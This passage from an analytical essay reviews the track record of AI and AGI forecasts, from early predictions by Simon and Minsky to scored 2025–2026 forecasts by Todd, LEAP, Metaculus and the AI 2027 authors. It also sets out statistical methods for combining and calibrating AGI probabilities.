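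AGI would be a computing technology, which is a reason to trust forecasts of it more than forecasts of human hibernation. This reasoning applies better to a superhuman AI researcher, which would not need to handle physical objects, than to the Metaculus definition of AGI, which includes assembling a model car.

Researchers can test trend extrapolation by hindcasting, which means fitting a trend only to data from before some past date and comparing the projection with what happened next. *Forecasting Technological Innovation* (2012) reports one such test, in which projections based on the amount produced were more accurate than those based on the passage of time. The result held for randomly chosen subsets of the technologies. If what holds for manufactured goods also holds for software, this favours AI forecasts that extrapolate from computation or spending over those that extrapolate only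 from the passage of time.

Simple statistics show how fast the errors should grow. Suppose the logarithm of some measure rises by the same amount each year on average, with independent random shocks of typical size $\sigma$. A forecaster who estimates the growth rate from $m$ past years and projects it $\tau$ years ahead has a typical error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

The first term under the root comes from shocks after the forecast. The second comes from error in the estimated growth rate, which matters more in longer forecasts. With ten years of data, the typical error is 2.0σ after three years, 3.4σ after seven and 7.7σ after twenty. METR's time-horizon trend sped up in 2024, so a forecaster who relies only on the recent pace has about three years of data, which raises the typical error after seven years to 4.8σ.

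When a trend is steep, an error in the projected level has less effect on the predicted date. METR's horizon grows about tenfold a year, so a projection that is wrong by a factor of ten puts the date off by a year. For a technology that improves by 10% a year, the same error would put it off by 24 years. Steep trends are therefore good for predicting dates as long as the pace holds and the forecaster knows what level to aim for, but nobody knows what that level is for AGI.

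According to Luu, Kurzweil went wrong in his assumption about pace. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year annually. Luu puts the actual rate at 0.2 years in the US and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil extrapolated an acceleration from data that showed roughly straight or slowing growth. Forecasters who assume that each doubling of METR's horizon will come faster than the last should be able to point to that acceleration in the measurements.

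### Predictions of human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI are the major exception to computing's good record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. Both deadlines passed decades ago without such a machine being built.

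These two predictions are famous partly because they were so wrong. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found that public predictions from before 1980 look more optimistic than later ones, but there are only six of these early predictions. Responses to a larger survey from the period were not unusually optimistic, and most of the computer scientists surveyed did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Simon's prediction is therefore weak evidence of what researchers in general believed.

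In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used 95 predictions made since 1950 that gave a date for AI. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the middle of a range or, where the predictor gave one, the year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving. The predictions were often fifty years apart.

Past predictions give limited support to the saying that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put it between 16 and 25 years ahead, but Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster among experts weak evidence of a preference for that range. AI Impacts found some support for the saying's implication that the distance stays the same as the years go by. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar distributions, and the correlation between the year a prediction was made and the number of years it looked ahead was only 0.13.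 But most of the predictions came from the last decade or two of the collection, so they provide little evidence about the long run.

If predictors had always put a technology the same number of years away, that would not by itself show they were foolish. Someone who thinks the technology has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, will always give the same number of years. With a yearly chance of 3.4%, the median is about twenty years away, so forecasts made in 1965, 1985 and 2005 would all have missed by now. Even if the 3.4% estimate were right, there would be a one in eight chance of three such misses in a row.

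Recent forecasts may be wrong, but they do not fit the saying that AGI is always the same number of years away. The median Metaculus forecast put AGI about 50 years away in 2020 and less than three and a half years away in December 2026.

**Experts and amateurs.** The best-known claim in Armstrong and Sotala's paper is that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. This is wrong, or at least the paper doesn't support it. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the claim to a mistake in how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and both authors agreed. Sotala (2016), under the same title, explained that he had coded the data in one way and that a misunderstanding about its meaning had led to the false conclusion. Armstrong and Sotala had already repeated the claim in a 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous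 AI predictions*.

The cluster remains after the correction, because the total of 34 does not depend on who counts as an expert. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the corrected data, in which people who worked specifically on AGI appeared more optimistic than other AI researchers. The recent surveys show the same pattern, and in both cases it is unclear whether knowledge or selection explains it.

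Armstrong and Sotala also pointed out that 15 predictions had already failed, and that these looked much like the rest. This comparison is less informative than it seems. AGI had not arrived by 2012, so the failed predictions were simply the ones with dates before then, and their resemblance to the others mostly shows that people's predictions had not changed much.

According to the Maes–Garreau law, people predict that exciting technologies will arrive just before their own deaths. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases. Only 12 of these predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the gaps between predicted dates and expected deaths had been spread evenly over sixty years, about 17% of the predictions would have fallen within five years.

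AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found almost no correlation (−0.017) between predictors' ages and how long they expected to wait for AGI. If the hope of living to see AGI shaped their predictions, older people would tend to predict shorter waits. Many people do predict AGI within their lifetimes, but a prediction of "in twenty years" usually falls within the lifetime of anyone under 60.

### Famous misses in both directions

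Some experts have been just as wrong in expecting progress to be slower than it was. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from transforming atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and, by his own account, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction almost at once. The first controlled chain reaction ran in Chicago in December 1942, just over nine years after the speech.

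In 1901, after disappointing glider tests, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. If Wilbur meant fifty years as a median, with the same chance of success each year, his forecast implied about a 3% chance of a flight that soon. A leading researcher's confident "not for decades" is therefore not proof that AGI won't arrive by 2031.

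Self-driving cars are the obvious example of the opposite mistake, expecting a technology too soon. In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. In 2016, Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he promised over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla missed both dates. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020.

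The service Brin predicted within five years took eight, and it was available in only one place. Fye and colleagues allow a five-year forecast a margin of a year and a half, which Brin missed by about 19 months. He was right that the technology was feasible, since Google's engineers had working prototypes in 2012. New Space Economy recommends separate forecasts for feasibility, demonstration, deployment, adoption and large economic effects, because a forecaster can be right about feasibility and years off on the rest. Definitions of AGI differ on which of these stages counts as its arrival.

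Nobody can tell from such stories whether experts are more often too early or too late, because people retell the most embarrassing cases. Fye and colleagues found the two errors equally common across technologies in general. A fairer test for a single subject needs predictions written down in advance and later scored in full. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. He began grading them a year later in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019).

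## How recent AI forecasts have scored

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own for FrontierMath. He had expected AI to reach 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. He was therefore off by more than three years, even though he had been more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
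| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

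Todd blames two mistakes for his low numbers. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also treated all percentage points as equal, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an improvement as one from 10% to 20%.

The second mistake is easier to see in odds. OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on FrontierMath in December 2024, or odds of 0.32 to 1. A year later the best score was about 41%, or odds of 0.69 to 1. If the odds had grown by the same factor again, the score would have reached about 60% by the end of 2026, nearly twice Todd's forecast but still far below 94%. Progress also accelerated in 2026, so better arithmetic alone would not have produced an accurate forecast.

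Todd's scoring exaggerates the pattern somewhat because he wrote in October about forecasts for the end of December. A forecast can be proved too low as soon as the actual figure passes it, but it can't be proved too high until the date arrives. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for all the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may yet turn out too high.

Forecasts scored after their deadline look more balanced. At the start of 2025, 421 volunteers predicted that year's results in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI found that their median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right. They were also close on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. They were too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual 82%), and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs (88%, against 81%). Timing helped them. *How 2025 AI forecasts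 fared so far* reports that by the end of 2024, a year early, AI had already passed the median FrontierMath forecast made before o3.

### Who erred most

According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

An earlier contest gave a similar ranking. From 2021 to 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores, including scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. Sarma and colleagues report that Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while those of superforecasters on the Hypermind platform were furthest below the actual scores. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' had not.

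The gap between experts and superforecasters was smaller in 2026. In April, when METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel how long it would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. METR's May figure of 3 hours 6 minutes came out before the survey closed.

Those medians match METR's old growth rate. If the horizon doubled every seven months from April, it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of December. If it doubled every four months, as it had recently, it would reach 6.4 hours. Todd made the same mistake in early 2025, but the panel had another year of data showing the faster rate.

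### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

The authors of the *AI 2027* scenario grade it themselves, using a "pace of progress" multiplier:

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{actual progress since the scenario began}}{\text{progress the scenario predicted for the same period}}$$

A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain in percentage points.

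In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%, using data through 2025. In July, they added a note raising it to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70–90%.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The February grading covered 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power. Averaging within each category first, then across categories, gave 58–66%. Treating all 15 equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the first method because they consider computing power less informative than what AI can do with it. That is sensible, but the choice of method affects the overall figure as much as six months of new data.

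The lowest grade was 17%, for the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. It mostly reflects a mistaken estimate of the starting point. To use invented numbers, suppose the forecast was that AI made research 1.2 times as fast at the start and would make it 1.5 times as fast by the end of 2025. If the true figures were 1.05 and 1.25, the speed-up grew by 0.2, two-thirds of the predicted 0.3. Measured from the assumed 1.2, however, it grew by only 0.05, or 17% of the prediction. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo called the grade harsh for this reason.

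Scoring the forecast of METR's time horizon raises a different problem, because the authors had published a graph with an error. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph. The 1.04 figure is a fairer test of the model, and the 0.66 figure is a fairer test of what readers saw.

The August grading also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and it graded AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. These changes may account for some of the rise from 65%. Revenue, which the authors did not have to estimate, also rose relative to the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion at the end of 2025, against $18 billion in the scenario. By September 2026, Anthropic's was about $65 billion, against $38 billion for the scenario's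 leading company.

Dividing the scenario's timeline by the actual pace of progress gives an adjusted date. The scenario's rapid automation of research begins at the start of 2027, almost 21 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which gives late 2027. At 70–90%, the date falls between March and October 2027. These dates assume that the pace stays the same. In February the authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their adjusted date to mid-2028.

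The scenario did worse on politics and public opinion. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* names public attention to AI as its biggest error, although the authors suspect the survey they chose is a poor measure. The chapter "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, has not come true. The scenario also had the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but at the end of 2025 the lead was two months at most.

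Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team included details it considered unlikely because a scenario made only of the most likely events would contain too few surprises. He recalls a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% for one important detail, the goals that the AIs develop. The number of details that came true therefore can't show whether the team is well calibrated. The scenario's pace is a more useful measure. It was 10–30% too fast in a scenario set near the team's most likely year, which is a good result compared with most of the forecasts that Todd scored.

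*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard (2026)* grades a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that forecast AGI by 2027. Of the essay's eight main predictions, three were on track in mid-2026, one was clearly wrong, and four were still open or too early to grade. The wrong one was that freely available models would fall far behind.

### Mathematics

Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The AI Impacts researchers' median date for AI to solve a problem of that class was about 2054. LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, and Todd gave 7%.

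The LEAP forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81 and Todd's gets 0.86, both close to the worst possible score of 1. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

Metaculus users came somewhat closer. In about November 2025, the 230 forecasters on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) gave AI a 38% chance, which would score 0.38. The median forecast on *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024) was still December 2035 in June 2026, but that question had only 17 forecasters and also requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

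In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Yet in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, including that AI agents would be unreliable. A forecaster can predict AI's failures very well for one year and still miss the biggest advance of the next.

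An even earlier success rested on just two data points. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would do the same at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50 (2026)* reports that listeners took this for a joke because the evidence was so thin, but that it now looks conservative. The forecast is probably famous partly because it worked, since people rarely retell two-point extrapolations that failed.

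**The Mathematical Olympiad.** Forecasters in the XPT, a 2022 tournament, predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal standard, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language and the systems needed days of computing. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier (2026)* reports that in 2025 Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, a gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

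The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to this outcome and to three benchmark results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Bayes factor for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

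The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are not independent. If they count as a single result, the factor is about 3 in favour of the experts. If they were independent, the factors would multiply to about 65.

Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So the superforecasters' low forecasts for AI progress did not come from a general habit of expecting little change.

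Individual forecasters in the XPT also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and their combined forecasts did not clearly beat it either. This is partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly.

### The researchers' milestones

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In 2023, Alexander graded their median dates in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, six milestones arrived earlier than forecast and six later, and only one fell outside the researchers' 90% range. The researchers correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

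The 2022 survey repeated the questions with mostly new respondents, and its forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than predicted and none came later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. Within three months of the survey's end, ChatGPT met five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

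The score of nine milestones early and none late is only limited evidence against the forecasts. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander graded it in 2023. The eight results outside the 90% range are better evidence, because well-calibrated researchers should rarely have been that surprised within a year.

Alexander suspects that many respondents gave a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the current year. The typical predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. Someone who always says "six years" will seem accurate at some times and far off at others, so the surveys could differ even if respondents' skill didn't change.

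The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 respondents expected it in 2037. AI did it by 2026, so the second group's error was about a quarter of the first's.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who both worked for Metaculus, scored all its AI questions with known outcomes in 2023. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.207. The skill-weighted aggregate that Metaculus also ran at the time scored 0.182. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

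Critics had called Metaculus's AI forecasts close to chance. The best argument in the reply to them is that even a perfect forecaster scores poorly on difficult questions. If the Community Prediction had been perfectly calibrated on these questions, it would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

But a constant forecast of 50% is easy to beat. If 30% of the questions had resolved as "yes", a forecaster who knew only that and said 30% every time would score 0.21, about the same as the Metaculus crowd. Alexander cites a comparison in which the crowd beat a stronger baseline, Laplace's rule, on AI questions, though by less than on questions in general.

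On the 88 questions with a numerical answer or a date, the crowd scored 0.096, which is the average of the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as "by 2027" and "by 2028". That is clearly better than the 0.172 it would have scored by spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. The AGI forecast also predicts a date, but Mühlbacher and Scoblic warn that a good record across all AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

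Forecasts can also be biased towards fast or slow progress, which accuracy scores don't measure. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked for this bias in 69 questions from a tournament with cash prizes. He found none overall, but forecasters underestimated benchmark results and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as share prices, though this could have been chance. When their forecasts were too high, they were usually far too high, with the true value falling more often in the lowest tenth of their range than in the rest of the lower half.

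*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, an earlier study, also found that forecasters were too confident and were surprised in both directions. The quartile range in an AGI forecast may therefore be too narrow at both ends.

### The State of AI Report

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The predictions for 2026 did worst on full hits, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

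*2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, an outside commentary, called the State of AI Report's self-assigned grades for the previous year "tough but fair", although forecasters who grade themselves can be tempted to be generous. The report's score was five out of ten, when a seven would have been defensible.

Many of the predictions that missed came true later. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Asian chip makers would become part of the trade war between the US and China within a year, but this didn't happen until 2022. Predictions about products and companies scored 75% with half credit, compared with 38% for those about geopolitics and investment.

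State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine open predictions, one of which reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It has no definition or probability, although the report's rules call for a named event, a threshold and a deadline. If a company announces AGI in 2027 but no system can assemble the model car in the Metaculus criteria, graders could justify marking the prediction right or wrong. The report's 48% hit rate on earlier predictions doesn't mean this one has a 48% chance, because the hits include safe predictions, such as that rivals would fail to weaken Nvidia's market position, and the report had never predicted anything as large as AGI.

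### Predictions that came too early

Some well-known people have expected too much from AI.

**Hinton on radiologists.** In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and the country still had too few. The advice was clearly bad, but the headcount is a weaker test of the forecast, since Hinton spoke of how well AI would do the work, and hospitals could keep hiring even if AI read some scans better. He was wrong to assume that better AI would quickly reduce the need for radiologists.

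**Musk on superhuman AI.** Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* records Elon Musk's claim of April 2024 as "AI will be smarter than any single human by end of 2025". AI came close in some subjects, as the Olympiad result shows, but the claim covers more than mathematics. In OpenAI's GDPval test, professionals compared AI's work with that of experienced colleagues on tasks from 44 occupations. The best model of 2025 matched or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons. Musk's claim was wrong, since AI still fell short of good professionals.

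**Amodei on code.** AI Forecast Ledger lists Dario Amodei's prediction for 2025 as "AI writes 90% of code" and marks it as missed, which is correct if the claim covered all the world's code. Amodei was right about the direction but far too early for companies other than his own, Anthropic. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), the claim narrowed to code "at Anthropic" after the deadline passed. The narrower claim is much easier to meet, because a company that builds coding AI adopts it sooner than most others.

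Todd's rule is to stretch company leaders' six-month promises to as much as 18 months, which allows for errors like Amodei's but not Hinton's. AI Forecast Ledger does count one bold prediction as a hit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, bet the researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025.

### Benchmarks and broader effects

A popular summary of this record is that people underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its effects on the world.

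| Forecasts | Test scores | Broader measures |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament (Prieto) | Too low | Research papers too high; economic indicators about right |
| XPT (Forecasting Research Institute) | Too low | No AI results yet |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 (Epoch AI) | Mostly close | Revenue far too low; public concern too high |
| LEAP panel (Todd) | Too low | Revenue and use at work too low; GDP and jobs about right |
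| *AI 2027* (Lifland and Kokotajlo) | SWE-bench too high | Revenue too low; public attention too high |

The first half of the summary is mostly right, though it doesn't hold for the AI Digest volunteers or for *AI 2027*, which predicted fast progress. The second half doesn't hold for revenue. The volunteers expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold in the year, and it grew almost fivefold.

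Most of the overestimates were about how other people would react. The volunteers thought that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but 0.6% did. *AI 2027* predicted that the Chinese government would act by mid-2026. Hinton expected hospitals to need fewer radiologists. A company can buy an AI subscription in minutes, but voters, governments and hospitals take years to change course, so revenue can exceed forecasts while the other effects take longer than predicted.

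Prieto's overestimates are weaker support for the pattern. One of his measures was the computing power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. Another was the number of new papers over about six months, which depends on conference deadlines.

### Do these errors bear on AGI dates?

Long lists of beaten forecasts look like a lot of evidence, but test scores and revenue tend to rise together. If *n* results have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

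$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten benchmark results with a correlation of 0.7 between each pair provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent results. Results from 2021–2023, 2025 and 2026 may be partly independent of one another, so the record since 2021 amounts to perhaps a handful of independent tests.

Choosing examples in hindsight adds to the problem. People are unlikely to write about a benchmark on which AI did as expected. Test designers also aim for problems that current models fail, and companies then train their models to solve them. The LEAP, XPT and AI Digest questions are safer evidence because the organisers chose them before knowing the answers.

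Skill at predicting benchmark results also doesn't seem to be linked to any particular view of AGI. Epoch AI compared AI Digest volunteers who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. In the XPT, participants' accuracy on the questions settled so far had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks.

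This makes sense if the disagreement is about what benchmarks mean. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, could agree on next year's test scores and still forecast AGI decades apart, because Erdil thinks the scores are weaker evidence that AI can do whole jobs. Someone with Erdil's view has no reason to change their date because of a 94% score on FrontierMath. But someone who expected AGI late because they thought AI would struggle with research-level mathematics does have to change theirs, and they should give the Navier–Stokes solution more weight than the FrontierMath score.

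For forecasts that use the Metaculus definition, the relevant past predictions may even have erred by expecting progress too soon, because one of the definition's four tests is physical. The 2016 researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. It still couldn't when Alexander graded their forecasts in 2023, although it could already write history essays.

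## Adjusting a quoted probability for base rates and track records

Famous early predictions of human-level AI gave dates that were too soon, which is a reason to lower a quoted AGI probability, but recent forecasts of AI's test scores were mostly too low, which is a reason to raise it. The table converts the main figures to the same two dates so that they can be compared before any adjustment. An asterisk marks a figure that the forecasters did not state. Most of these figures assume a constant hazard between or beyond the dates the forecasters did state, and those in the last two rows come from formulas.

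| Evidence | When | What has to happen | By end of 2027 | By end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, the quoted forecast | December 2024 | Metaculus conditions | 25% | 50% |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | Metaculus conditions | 22%* | 56%* |
| Metaculus | 6 December 2026 | Metaculus conditions | 20%* | 59–65%* |
| Kalshi traders | June 2026 | Any company announces AGI | 46%* | 75%* |
| AI Impacts researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 10% | 20%* |
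| AI Impacts researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation automatable | 3%* | 6%* |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Majority of panel agrees that AGI exists | 3%* | 9%* |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI, with no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% | Not given |
| Laplace's rule | End of 2026 | Any goal that AI research has pursued since 1956 without success | 1.4%* | 6.5%* |
| Davidson's priors | End of 2026 | Software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as people | 0.3–2.2%* | 1.3–10%* |

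### Where the figures clash

The forecasts for the end of 2031 range from about 1% to 75%. Differing definitions explain some of this range, including the high Kalshi figure and the gap between the two AI Impacts answers. The gap between Metaculus and LEAP is harder to explain. Both forecasts date from the middle of 2026, and their odds differ by a factor of 13.

The 2027 figures also differ, with 35–65% from the AI Futures Project and only about 20% from Metaculus. They could both be right, because the Metaculus question also requires the AI to assemble a model car, and its forecast must allow for any government slowdown. But the Metaculus median date on 6 December was only seven months earlier than it had been in mid-2026, so the November news seems to have changed its users' forecasts much less than the AI Futures Project's.

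Much of the remaining disagreement is about how soon AI would master other fields after automating AI research. METR's evidence doesn't cover that question, as Tadepalli objected.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

Suppose a reader wants one number for the end of 2031 and takes two figures seriously: 6.5% from Laplace's rule, which uses only the number of years without AGI, and 56% from the mid-2026 Metaculus quartiles. The simplest method is to average the probabilities, with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

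$$p = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

With equal weights, this gives 31%. The alternative is to average the logarithms of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_i w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The odds are 0.069 to 1 for Laplace's rule and 1.27 to 1 for Metaculus. With equal weights, the combined odds are √(0.069 × 1.27), or 0.30 to 1, which is a probability of 23%.

Averaging log-odds gives more influence to extreme probabilities. Replacing Laplace's 6.5% with the 1.3% from Davidson's calendar-year prior lowers the average of the probabilities from 31% to 29%, but it lowers the log-odds average from 23% to 11%.

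Each method has a mathematical drawback. Log-odds averages for "by the end of 2027", "in 2028–2031" and "later or never" add up to 97% instead of 100%. Averages of probabilities always add up to 100%, but the result depends on whether the reader accounts for new evidence before or after averaging. When new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the 31% becomes 42% if the reader updates the two figures and then averages them, and 48% if the reader averages first. With log-odds, the order makes no difference.

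For AGI, averaging the probabilities seems better, because the main doubt is about which approach to trust. But the weights matter much more than the method.

| Weight on Metaculus | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 8% |
| 25% | 19% | 13% |
| 50% | 31% | 23% |
| 75% | 44% | 38% |
| 90% | 51% | 49% |

A figure of "31% after adjusting for the base rate" mostly reflects a choice to weight the forecast and the base rate equally. For the end of 2027, equal weights give 12% or 6%, depending on the method.

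### Weighting by track record

Past accuracy so far barely changes how much weight each source should get. The update multiplies each source's weight by the probability it gave to what actually happened, then rescales the weights to total 100%. In December 2024, Laplace's rule gave a 97% chance of no AGI by the end of 2026, and the quoted Metaculus forecast implied about 82%. A reader who trusted them equally then should now give Laplace's rule 54% of the weight and Metaculus 46%. AI's recent test scores can't settle the weights either, because Laplace's rule makes no forecasts about tests.

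There is more evidence for comparing groups of people. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than experts did, and the 2022 tournament results favoured experts over superforecasters on AI questions by a factor of about 3. That would turn equal weights into 75% for experts and 25% for superforecasters. But the two groups' median dates for AGI in LEAP are only three years apart, so reweighting them barely changes the combined forecast. The large disagreements are between LEAP, Metaculus and the AI Futures Project, which have mostly forecast different things.

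A forecaster's good record may also cover only part of the problem. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo's technical forecasts held up well, including chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while they work, and a largest training run in 2024 of about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. His political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts mostly failed. Nardo argues that politics and the economy will increasingly determine how AI develops. If so, Kokotajlo's record is a better guide to when AI could reach a milestone than to whether governments will let it.

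### Correcting for calibration

If a forecaster has a long record, a reader can correct for its typical errors. A common formula adjusts the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the stated probability and *p′* the corrected one. A value of *b* below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. A positive *a* raises every forecast, which helps if events keep happening more often than the forecaster expected.

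Correcting for overconfidence hardly changes the 56%, because it is close to 50%. Setting *b* = 0.5 lowers it only to 53%. Correcting for a consistent bias changes it more. The corrected figure is 72% if the forecasters' odds are too low by a factor of two, and 39% if they are too high by the same factor.

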